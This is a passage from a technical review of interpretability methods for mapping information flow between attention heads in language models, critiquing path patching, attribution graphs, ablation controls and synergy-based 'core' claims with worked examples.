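| Paths that carry the original text to the induction heads | Effect explained |
|---|---|
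| Standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Other layer 0 heads may also pass on the token they are at, and the keys use only the preceding token | 48.6% |
| Keys and queries may also use several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Head 1.5's keys may also use the token it attends to | 73.5% |

The last step helps because head 1.5 does more than induction. It also attends to tokens that often repeat, regardless of what came before them. A claim that head 0.0 sends information to head 1.5 can therefore be correct even though it leaves out much of what head 1.5 does.

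Wang and colleagues used path patching to follow a longer chain in GPT-2 small. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 send information to the queries of these three. Patching those links made the copying heads attend more to "John". Further tests showed that the information included both John's identity and the position where his name first appeared, and that the position mattered more. This routing claim is unusually complete because it specifies the sender, the receiver and the receiving input, and has evidence about what is sent.

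*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used path patching to find a few key heads, then inspected their attention. Head 22.1 attended to all the candidate answers, and heads 23.11 and 26.14 attended mainly to the chosen one. The study describes head 22.1 as delivering the candidates to later components. The attention patterns fit that description, but they could also appear if the later heads found the candidates independently. Patching only the path from head 22.1 to head 26.14 would distinguish these two explanations.

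### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Since 2025, much of this work has moved from heads to learned features. An attribution graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives the usual formula. Leaving out a sum over layers, the strength of an edge is

$$\text{edge} = f^{\top} J\, g$$

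where f is the vector that the source feature writes, g is the direction that the target feature reads, and J is a matrix of derivatives that carries a small change from one to the other. To compute J, researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on that prompt. Contributions then simply add up, but the graph cannot explain why a head attended where it did.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The older graph showed an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the main question in induction.

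Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by splitting up the attention score. Before the weights are scaled to sum to one, the score is a product of the stream vectors at two tokens, so writing each vector as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_m\sum_n u_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n$$

Here u_m is a feature at the token that attends, v_n is a feature at the token it may attend to, and W_QK is a fixed matrix. The relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only in the part of these heads that determines attention. The model then stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

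They also recorded which heads carry each edge. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red, strong edges in both cases started from largely generic features at "banana", which did not explain why the answers differed. But different sets of heads carried the edges for the true and false statements. Shifting the attention of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds all the heads together hides this difference, which a map of components is meant to show.

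The newer method explains only the score for each token, but the final attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. Not everyone has adopted it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, still treats attention patterns as constants. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the features behind attention without training a sparse autoencoder. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now offers them with separate attention nodes for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It also lists the feature pairs that cause each node to attend where it does.

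### Effects that reach every component

Interventions avoid the main problem with recordings, but shared dynamics can still distort their results, most often through normalisation. Suppose head A's output has length 3 and the rest of the stream vector, at right angles to it, has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Setting A's output to zero leaves a vector of length 4. The model rescales this vector to the standard size before head B reads it, which makes everything else B reads 25% larger than it was before the intervention.

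If this happens at every token, B's queries and keys both grow by 25%, and its attention scores grow by 56%. If one token's score was 2 higher than its only competitor's, the gap grows to 3.1 and B's attention weight on that token rises from 0.88 to 0.96. B's behaviour changes, although its matrices may read nothing that A writes. The effect is causal, but it applies to every component that reads the same vector, so it is not evidence of a specific route from A to B. Heads with large outputs tend to look like hubs in any map built from ablations.

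Replacing A's output with its mean helps only if the output is fairly constant. If A writes (3, 0) on half the texts and (−3, 0) on the other half, the mean is (0, 0), so mean ablation is the same as removing A's output. Replacing it with A's output from another text keeps the length right, but the new output may not fit the rest of the stream. Suppose the other components write (5, 0) whenever A writes (−3, 0), because they all follow the same signal. Replacing A's (−3, 0) with (3, 0) then changes the total from (2, 0) to (8, 0), which is four times as long, so normalisation shrinks everything else that B reads to a quarter of its former size.

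Choosing two texts that differ only in the message under test keeps this shared signal the same, but the choice also determines what the test measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. The model normally completed this with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the figure to 82.5%, but replacing that input with the one from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0%. Both results are correct, probably because the head helps the model recognise that it has seen a number, whichever number it is.

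Ferrando and Voita found the same problem in a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a number higher than the starting year's last two digits. Earlier researchers had used ranges whose starting year ended in "01" as the contrast, but these also need a higher number, so the heads for comparing numbers were still active. When Ferrando and Voita changed the ending to "00", those heads became less important in the contrast.

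Path patching limits the change to one receiver, so removing A doesn't disturb the whole network at once, but normalisation can still affect that receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for instance, treat the normalisation step before a head as part of the head, so a change in the length of the stream vector counts as part of the path. A researcher can check for this by repeating the patch with the normalisation factor held at its original value. If B's response disappears, it came from the length of A's output. A researcher can also replace A's output with a random vector of the same length. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, such a vector is nearly at right angles to most of what B reads, so B should respond much less if the route is specific.

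Attribution methods have the opposite bias because they freeze or linearise the normalisation and so miss its effect. When a link scores low on attribution but high on ablation, normalisation is a likely reason, though saturated attention could also explain the difference.

### When other heads compensate

A small effect can be just as misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally contributed less, took over the copying. Kamath and colleagues found the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads to stop induction, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

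A test of a whole circuit can miss redundant routes for a similar reason. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components whose majority vote determines the answer. If there are five, any three are enough to determine the result, so a hypothesis that includes only three will pass the test perfectly while omitting two real routes.

Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary". To look for missing parts, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The circuit and the model stayed similar when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But when the researchers searched for the heads whose removal produced the largest gap, it reached 87% of the full model's original preference, so the circuit was far from complete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds such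 a search into the analysis. It requires the model's output to stay about the same when supposedly unused pieces of the weights are removed, even in the combination that changes the output most.

### Eighty heads and a distracting sentence

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026), a study of how language models copy irrelevant words, shows how much such controls matter. Putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before "The capital of China is" makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Earlier work had found heads whose removal reduces this effect and concluded that they are mostly specific to one kind of relation, such as countries and capitals. Zheng and Shi tested this conclusion on 19 kinds of relation in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

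For each relation, they trained an on-off switch for every head to find the 80 heads whose removal best restored the correct answer. They also searched for a global set of 80 on a mixture of all the relations. Their score is the gain in the model's preference for the correct answer over the distracting one, divided by the drop that the distracting sentence had caused, so 100% means full recovery.

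Zeroing the global heads gave an average score of 146%, slightly higher than the 140% for the sets tailored to each relation. The global set shared an average of 33 heads with each relation's set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. This overlap is better evidence of a common core than the finding that 75 of the 80 global heads appeared in at least one relation's set, because with 19 sets of 80 heads, about 63 would appear by chance.

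Removing 80 random heads gave −9%, and removing 80 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones gave −32%. So neither the number of heads removed nor damage to sensitive layers explains the recovery. But the control heads may write much less to the stream than the selected ones. Zheng and Shi don't report a control with heads of similar output length, which would show how much of the effect comes from normalisation.

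In a gentler intervention, they ran the same question without the distracting sentence, took the selected heads' outputs at the final token, and inserted them into the run that included the sentence.

| Heads | Set to zero | Replaced with outputs from the undistracted run |
|---|---|---|
| Global set | 146% | 60% |
| Heads found most often in the relation-specific searches | 135% | 52% |
| Heads found rarely in those searches | 8% | 6.5% |

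The replacements probably have roughly normal lengths, so 60% is the safer estimate of how much these heads contribute to the distraction. The drop from 146% also has other causes, since zeroing was applied to every token but replacement only to the last one, and the replacement scores come from a smaller sample of 100 cases. The three groups rank in the same order with both methods, which supports the conclusion that the common heads matter.

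The common heads also seem fairly specific to copying from context. On ordinary questions without a distraction, the correct answer was among the model's top three 84% of the time with the global set removed and 83% with the model intact. Removing the relation-specific sets lowered this to 78.5% on average. On harder tests where the model had to use the context, removing the global set lowered the share of correct answers in the top ten from 67% to 61%.

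None of this identifies a route between two heads. Zheng and Shi removed 80 sender heads at once and measured only the final answer, so the heads might pass the distracting word to each other, or each might write it to the residual stream independently. Path patching between pairs of these heads could show which happens.

### Following a named message

Intervening on every pair of heads takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know whether a map made from recordings can predict where interventions will have an effect. Transfer entropy is poorly suited to this because it does not identify what the information is about. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, argue that even with perfect measurements, Granger influence can be greater in the direction opposite to the message. They had earlier found this in certain networks where the receiver sends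 feedback to the sender.

Their alternative, M-information flow, starts with a message M, a variable that the researcher chooses, such as the name in a sentence. In the version for neural networks, a unit V with activity X_V has M-information flow if its activity reveals something about M, either alone or together with other units in the same layer. The amount is

$$F_M(V)=\max_{S} I\left(M\,;\,X_V\mid X_S\right)$$

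where S ranges over all sets of units in that layer, including the empty set.

The other units are necessary because a network can split a message between two units by an exclusive-or, so that neither unit alone carries any information about it. Measuring the units one at a time would then make the message seem to vanish in that layer and reappear in the next. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an unbroken path always connects the message's source to any output that depends on the message.

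Naming the message has a clear advantage for mapping heads. If the researcher picks the name at random, it is independent of the topic, the token position and the growth of the stream, so heads that share only those signals have no mutual information with M. But taking the maximum can still count some of a shared signal as flow. Suppose M and a shared signal g are independent fair coins, one head outputs M + g, and another head's output depends only on g. The second head's output contains no information about M by itself. But when the first head's output is known, g resolves the remaining uncertainty about M, so the definition gives the second head half a bit of flow.

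The measure also doesn't show which component sent the information in a transformer. If heads A and B both contain the name, B may have received it from A or read it directly from the residual stream.

### The pruning experiment

A year later, *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these flows predict the effect of cutting connections. The paper first gave two counterexamples showing that they do not always predict it.

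- **Flow without effect.** A unit may carry a lot of information about M while all its outgoing weights are zero. Removing it changes nothing.
- **Effect without flow.** A unit may control whether M gets through without containing anything about M. Suppose M is 0 or 1, and the next unit outputs M + W if that is positive and 0 otherwise. When the controlling unit W is 0, the output equals M. When W is −2, the output is always 0. W is independent of M and has no M-information flow. But if M is a fair coin and W takes each value half the time, removing W raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

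The second case is more worrying for transformers. A head that detects code and so makes another head attend to a variable's name works much like W. It determines whether the other head moves the name, though it doesn't contain the name. Attribution graphs with frozen attention miss such a head for a similar reason.

Venkatesh and colleagues trained small networks on biased data. One task was to predict from census records whether a person's income was above $50,000, in a sample where men were twice as likely as women to have high incomes. They tracked two messages, the correct answer and the person's sex. To estimate the flow, they trained classifiers to guess each message from the activity of one or more units. A classifier that guesses a balanced yes-or-no message correctly 90% of the time shows that the activity contains at least 0.53 bits of information about that message. They multiplied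 each unit's flow by the size of each outgoing weight to get a score for every connection.

They trained 100 networks for each setting and cut one connection at a time. The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow score and the change in accuracy or bias after cutting it. Bias is how much the output reveals about the protected trait. A negative correlation means that cutting connections with more flow tended to cause larger drops.

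| Data and network | Accuracy, first layer | Bias, first layer | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one hidden layer | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census data, one hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.52 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census data, two hidden layers | −0.57 | −0.62 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, five hidden layers | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

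In the small networks, the flows predicted the effects moderately well in the first layer and poorly in the last. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the poor result to redundancy, because the two output units encode the same yes-or-no answer and cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. In the digit network, which had 30 hidden units, the largest correlation in any layer was −0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance. The researchers suggest that a single connection matters too little in a network of that size. A large language model has far more components and many more ways to compensate for a lost connection.

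Part of the correlation may also come from the weights, because the score includes the weight and cutting a large weight tends to change the output more, whatever information it carries. The experiments that removed whole units avoid this problem because they ranked units only by flow. Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened the units with the most information about the protected trait relative to information about the correct answer. In the census data, this gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than weakening random units. In the artificial data, weakening units or connections chosen by such ratios reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

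Recordings can also help researchers choose useful interventions in larger models. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a network to recognise recurring attention patterns in code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. A classifier given only these patterns predicted with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, whether a completion would be correct. Removing heads the classifier had singled out raised the models' accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made accuracy collapse. This test also measured the effect on the final answer, so it shows that recordings can help select important heads, but not that they can identify links between them.

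To measure directly how well a map of links predicts the effects of interventions, a researcher can path patch a sample of highly ranked pairs and a random sample of all permitted pairs. The random sample is used to estimate how many links the map misses. Suppose 60 of the 200 highest-ranked pairs are real links, compared with 6 of 200 random pairs. The highest-ranked pairs are then ten times as likely to be real links as random pairs. But a 3% rate among all 507,904 permitted pairs in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would mean about 15,000 real links, nearly all of them outside the top 200.

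## Checking published maps of attention heads

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported that large language models develop a "synergistic core", a set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, that combine information from several sources. They found mostly redundancy in the early and late layers. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in the human brain, with redundancy highest in areas for sensing and movement and synergy highest in the association areas between them. The language model result is based on the norms of head outputs and how those norms change from token to token, so dynamics shared across heads could affect it.

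The researchers gave models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 60 short prompts, ranging from sentences with grammatical errors to requests for a dialogue in which one character comforts another. They recorded the norm of every head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. They calculated a synergy score and a redundancy score for every pair of heads, then ranked the heads by how far synergy outweighed redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that such a ranking misses synergy among three or more heads because it reflects only pairs.

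Swapping the two heads in a pair doesn't change their score, so the map doesn't show direction, and a high score doesn't mean that one head routes information to the other. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret synergy as a sign that heads integrate information, which is a stronger claim than that their norms are statistically related.

### How integrated information decomposition works

Suppose two heads, X₁ and X₂, together carry some information about a target Y. Partial information decomposition splits this information into four parts:

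$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}$$

Red is the redundancy, Syn is the synergy, and Un₁ and Un₂ are unique to one head. The information from the first head alone is Red + Un₁, and the information from the second alone is Red + Un₂. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the researcher needs a rule for one of the parts. The minimum-information rule sets the redundancy to whichever single-head amount is smaller. Synergy is then

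$$\text{Syn}=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-\max\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}$$

which is what both heads reveal beyond the more informative of the two.

The rule compares how much information each source provides, regardless of what the information is about. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and Y is the pair of results. Each coin provides a different bit about Y, but the rule still counts one bit as redundant. That leaves no unique information, so the other bit of the two-bit total is counted as synergy. Riedl and Rosas mention in an appendix that the rule can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They also write that no valid rule gives a higher redundancy. By the three equations, synergy increases with redundancy, so the rule also gives an upper limit on synergy.

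Integrated information decomposition extends the idea to time by using as its target the pair of values that the same two heads take at the next token. At both the present token and the next, the information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of them. Persistent redundancy is information that each head provides alone at both tokens, and persistent synergy is information that only the two heads together provide at both tokens.

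### Synergy between heads that do not interact

If both heads in the earlier shared-signal example instead have a noise variance of 1, one head alone provides 0.260 nats of information about the signal's next value, and both together provide 0.388 nats. The minimum-information rule therefore gives about 0.13 nats of synergy, even though the heads only record the same signal. The second recording helps only because averaging two noisy recordings reduces the noise.

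Persistent synergy is a different quantity, because its target is the heads' next values and not the signal itself. For two heads that follow one signal equally well, it is

$$I(\text{both};\text{both}') - 2\,I(\text{both};\text{one}') + I(\text{one};\text{one}')$$

where the prime marks the next token. In the example this comes to 0.223 − 2 × 0.157 + 0.113, or 0.022 nats.

Persistent synergy can appear even when two heads share no signal. Suppose the norms of two heads are independent, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with its own value one token earlier. Each head then provides 0.144 nats about its own next value and nothing about the other's. We would want to call all of this information unique. But each head also provides 0.144 nats about the *pair* of next values, and the rule treats these two equal amounts as the same information. The result is a persistent synergy of 0.288 nats, balanced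 by negative values among the other parts. For any two independent heads with Gaussian signals, persistent synergy is twice the information that the less predictable head provides about its own next value.

The table gives both scores in nats for several pairs. In none of them does either head affect the other.

| Pair of heads | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal, noise variance 0.1 in both | 0.553 | 0.009 |
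| Same signal, noise variance 1 in both | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Same signal, noise variance 0.1 in one and 1 in the other | 0.113 | 0.0002 |
| Two unrelated signals, noise variance 1 in both | 0 | 0.226 |
| No signal, each head correlated 0.5 with its own past | 0 | 0.288 |

A shared signal with uneven noise can produce a synergistic core. Suppose all the heads in a model follow one signal, half of them with a noise variance of 0.1 and half with a noise variance of 1. The noisier heads then have an average synergy of 0.011 nats and an average redundancy of 0.113 nats, while the less noisy heads have an average synergy of 0.004 nats and an average redundancy of 0.333 nats. If the noisier heads were in the middle layers, the map would show a synergistic middle and a redundant periphery.

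It may be more realistic to assume that different groups of heads follow different signals, such as the topic, the layout of the text or the grammar of the current sentence. With a noise variance of 1, two heads in the same group have a synergy of 0.022 nats, and two heads in different groups have ten times as much. Redundancy exists only within groups. A network drawn from the redundancy scores would therefore split into separate modules, while one drawn from the synergy scores would connect heads across the whole model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report this contrast in their models and point out that brains have it too. The similarity may be real, but heads that follow several unrelated signals would produce the same contrast without exchanging any information.

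A simple test is to pair one head's series from one text with the other head's series from a different text. If persistent synergy stays as high, it doesn't come from interaction between the heads. These mismatched pairs protect poorly against shared signals, but they keep each head's own memory, so here they would catch the more serious error of mistaking that memory for interaction. The study's methods section doesn't describe this comparison, and its appendix contains only the prompts.

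### Training, ablation and fine-tuning

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues present three further kinds of evidence, the first of which comes from training. Networks with random weights had no synergistic core, and in Pythia-1B the core developed during training. The pattern therefore doesn't follow from the architecture or the formulas alone. But this evidence doesn't separate integration from shared dynamics, because training creates both. Massive activations, for example, also develop during training and persist through the middle layers. They usually occur at the first token, which is not among the generated tokens, so they would not enter the recording directly. But attention sinks could, because a head's output shrinks when it shifts its attention to the first token.

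The second kind of evidence comes from ablation. The researchers removed heads one after another, either from most to least synergistic or in random order. They ran the damaged model on text the intact model had written and compared the two models' probabilities for every next token. Feeding both models the same text is a good precaution, because otherwise one early difference in wording could change everything after it. Removing the synergistic heads disproportionately changed the predictions and impaired mathematical reasoning.

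So the ranking does find heads that matter, but it is harder to tell whether they matter because they integrate information. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random order takes heads from every layer, and any middle-layer heads might be more important than average. Heads with large outputs might be too. The methods section describes no comparison with random heads from the same layers or with heads of similar output length. Zheng and Shi used the same-layer control in their study of distracting sentences, so it is practical.

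The other reason is that low redundancy raises a head's rank. If no other head has a similar signal, there may be none that can take over when that head is removed. Removing it would then do more damage than removing one of twenty similar heads, even if it never combined any information. Ablating heads matched for redundancy but different in synergy would distinguish between these explanations.

Earlier studies found that one can remove many middle layers of a language model with little loss of performance, which seems to conflict with the idea of a core in those layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that need little integration. This is reasonable, and one could test it by removing the same heads and comparing the damage across tasks that differ in how many facts the model must combine.

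For the third kind of evidence, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens the attempts that score well. They trained only the synergistic core, only the redundant part, or only a random part of the model, with five runs of 5,000 steps for each. Training the core gave significantly higher scores on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, than training either other part. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, training the core had no such advantage.

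For each run they reported the best of six evaluations between steps 2,500 and 5,000, which raises scores in every condition, and most where accuracy fluctuates most. The comparison also lacks a group of ordinary middle-layer heads. But the core's advantage disappeared under supervised fine-tuning, so it can't simply be that these heads are easier to train in general. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing which heads to train, even if it's unclear what the synergy score measures.

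### Composition and preservation

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* uses the same two scores but calls persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation". A head's orientation is its average composition score minus its average preservation score. The researchers computed these from five models' answers to ten school math problems, with Qwen3-8B as the main case. They concluded that outer layers preserve and route information while middle layers transform it.

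They standardised each series first so the scores would depend on patterns in time and not on scale. As with transfer entropy, standardising does not change a Gaussian estimate, so the values in the table above also apply to standardised heads. The study includes no surrogate data.

The pattern also varies more than the study's summary suggests. A table marks all five models as showing the layer pattern, but composition-oriented and preservation-oriented heads alternate in Llama 3.1 8B, and the pattern in Gemma 3 12B is broad and noisy. In Qwen3-4B, the composition-oriented region starts early. The researchers reply that the region only has to lie away from the outermost layers. That condition is easy to satisfy, because in a 36-layer model a layer picked at random would avoid the four outermost layers at each end 78% of the time.

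The researchers also tested whether middle layers represent abstract rules. The rule ABBA, for example, can appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. They trained a classifier on one vocabulary to recognise six such rules from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers. The sequences for different rules were equally long, so the classifier couldn't rely on length.

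A companion test is less convincing. It used CKA to compare the two vocabularies' representations on three rules of three words and three rules of four words. Sequences of different lengths end at different positions, so a layer that encodes position would look similar in both vocabularies even if it encoded nothing about the rules. Token position could therefore produce part of the result, and using rules of equal length would have prevented this.

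The interventions on layers come closest to testing a route. Let Δ_l be what layer l adds to the residual stream. The researchers subtracted the contribution of an earlier layer s from the input of layer l, recomputed only layer l, and measured the relative change:

$$D(s,l)=\frac{\lVert\Delta_l-\tilde\Delta_l\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_l\rVert}$$

where the tilde marks the value after the subtraction. Everything between the two layers stays as it was, so a large D means that layer l responds directly to what layer s wrote. The largest changes tended to come from source layers in the middle of the network. This is good evidence that later layers depend on the middle ones, and for once the test names both a sender and a receiver.

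However, the subtraction also changes the length of the vector that layer l reads, so normalisation could account for part of D, especially when layer s's output is large. The test also treats each layer as one component, so it can't identify which heads send or receive the information.

For heads, the study used cumulative ablation. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on the math problems fell most when the researchers removed the most composition-oriented heads first, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they began with the preservation-oriented heads. The ranking was broadly the same in the other models. Leaving out the first and last layers made the comparison fairer, but the random heads could still come from any layer in between. A head that scores high on composition and low on preservation is also, again, one that other heads are unlikely to duplicate.

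### The case for information decomposition

Riedl and Rosas defend the general approach. Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study. They argue that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many different things, which makes claims about them hard to compare or dispute. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. People who disagree would then at least have the same quantity to measure, whether the parts are attention heads, AI agents or a person working with an AI.

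Riedl and Rosas rank evidence about synergy on five levels: detecting it, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and making predictions. They credit the core study with detecting synergy through its scores, locating it in the middle layers, identifying its causal role through ablations and controlling it through fine-tuning. For predictions, they offer conjectures that others could test. In the main text, they describe the core as causally necessary for abilities that require integration.

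In their own guidelines, they recommend more caution. They say that researchers who rank heads based on pairs need surrogate data as a null model, and should add ablation before making causal claims. Researchers should also show that their findings come from interaction rather than shared cues, autocorrelation or estimation bias. For time series, they recommend making surrogates by shuffling blocks of the recording. They add that synergy in observations is not the same as synergy under intervention.

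Another recommendation is to test the whole calculation on systems with known answers. In one of these, called UNQ, two independent sources each supply their own part of the target, as the two coins do. Riedl and Rosas note that the minimum-information rule and an alternative called BROJA give different answers for this case. Testing the calculation on UNQ would have shown that persistent synergy can be high for heads that share no information.

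An earlier study by Riedl followed more of this advice, and its checks would also suit attention heads. Each AI agent in a group of ten proposed a number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl compared the synergy scores with surrogates, used one null model specifically to account for autocorrelation, and repeated the analysis with a second redundancy rule. He also randomly assigned the groups different instructions.

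None of these checks would show that two particular heads work together. To test that, one can remove the heads separately and then together. If removing either head raises the loss by 0.3, and removing both also raises it by 0.3, the model needs both heads at once, as in an exclusive-or. If removing either one does nothing but removing both raises the loss by 0.3, each can replace the other. If removing each one raises the loss by 0.15 and removing both raises it by 0.3, they contribute independently. A high synergy score should predict the first result. We would learn much more about the core by comparing synergy scores with these results on a few hundred pairs, with normalisation held fixed, than by ablating the whole ranking again.

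### Groups of heads that are active together

A different kind of map groups heads that tend to be active at the same time. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, asks whether such groups are circuits, meaning sets of heads that jointly perform a function. Xu notes that heads may instead fire together because of a common upstream driver, such as a shared input or a trend with position.

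The study recorded the largest attention weight of each head at one token in each of 2,000 texts and marked it as above or below that head's median. Taking one token per text avoids memory between neighbouring tokens. The study then predicted each head's state from the states of all the others and grouped the heads with the strongest connections. Xu chose among the groupings using labels from earlier work that describe what individual heads attend to, so the search relied partly on prior knowledge of the heads. Finally, Xu removed the best group and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size.

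The most distinct group was five heads in layer 0 of OLMo 1B, measured on artificial texts with repeated patterns. They were connected to each other about six times as strongly as to other heads, even though the calculation took every other head into account. Heads in the same layer cannot send information to each other within a run, so these connections show that heads can have strong statistical links without any routing between them.

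Removing the five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from the same layer. Removing all 16 heads in the layer raised it by 1.78, so these five account for nearly all of what layer 0 contributes here. But the intact model was already failing at the task, so there was little ability for the ablation to remove. The intact model predicted the right token in 1% of cases, and its loss of 9.47 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 13,000 for that token.

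Groups also passed in Pythia 1B and on natural text. In all four tests on these two models, the chosen group did more damage to loss than any of the five random sets. But with only five random sets, a group no more important than the others would come first one time in six. The standard deviation of five values is also unreliable, and Xu points out that one score of 36 standard deviations came from random sets that happened to be very similar.

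In Pythia 1B on natural text, removing the group lowered the target token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, by 52.5 standard deviations more than random removals did. The loss rose by only 1.95. Xu thinks that later components partly make up for the missing heads. Alternatively, the logits of competing tokens may have fallen too. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so an equal drop in all of them would leave it unchanged.

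The approach failed in a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. After finding no clear groups, Xu sorted the texts by the experts the router had chosen and looked for groups within each category. One grouping matched the known head types 3.05 standard deviations better than random divisions of the texts did. But removing the resulting group of heads improved the model's predictions, more so on texts outside the category in which the group had appeared, so the grouping had not identified a working circuit.

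Xu also followed head types through training. In two models, heads that attend to the first token mattered for prediction roughly 2 billion training tokens before their attention pattern formed. At one stage, heads that attend to the previous token had a sharp pattern, but removing them did no particular harm. Attention patterns can therefore be misleading about which heads matter.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, tried to detect whether one model had been copied from another. They borrowed a method for mapping brain networks to find groups of coordinates in the residual stream that are active together. They split each model's activity on ten texts into 64 of these networks, then looked for the pair, one from each model, whose activity correlated most strongly. The best pair had an average correlation of 0.95 between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and 0.96 between Qwen2.5 7B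 and its instruction-tuned version.

The method compares ranks, so two networks that both rise steadily along a text correlate perfectly. Taking the best of 64 × 64 pairs also tends to produce high values. Liu and colleagues report that models with separate origins don't show the same consistency, which suggests that a common trend is not the whole explanation. The networks have no direction, and Liu and colleagues make no claim about what one component sends to another.

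### Two uses of the name transfer entropy

Barham (2025), in *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, comes closest in aim to the maps that physicists and neuroscientists draw. In the abstract, Barham takes inspiration from neuroscience and proposes using transfer entropy to map flows between the components of a transformer, and also to answer criticisms of the measure. The abstract doesn't mention a link between particular components or a test by intervention. A method of this kind would need to deal with the false links that a common signal produces.

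*MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) also uses the term "transfer entropy", but for a different quantity. It masks an attention layer and measures how much the entropy of a later layer's output changes, to find attention layers that can be removed with little effect on the final layer. Because masking changes the network, this method avoids the main weakness of ordinary transfer entropy. But entropy measures only how varied the output is. If the later layer had two equally common outputs and masking swapped them, every output would change but the entropy would stay the same. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the masked layer sent nothing.

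### Claims and verdicts

In the table, "supported" means that the evidence favours the claim as worded, even if some controls are missing.

| Claim | Controls passed | Controls missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer heads have more persistent synergy relative to redundancy (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues) | Several model families; untrained networks | Surrogates that keep each head's memory; a second redundancy rule | Supported as a description of the scores |
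| Heads in the synergistic core matter more for the model's output (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues) | Ablation against a random order; fine-tuning of different parts | Random heads matched by layer, output length and redundancy | Supported |
| Heads in the core integrate information by interacting (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues; Riedl and Rosas) | None that separates interaction from memory or shared signals | Surrogates; removal of heads singly and in pairs; path patching | Untested |
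| Composition-oriented heads matter more for solving math problems (*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*) | Ablation against random and reversed orders, without the first and last layers | Heads matched by layer, output length and redundancy | Supported |
| Later layers directly use what middle layers write (*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*) | Subtraction from one receiving layer at a time | Fixed normalisation; random vectors of equal length | Supported for layers, untested for heads |
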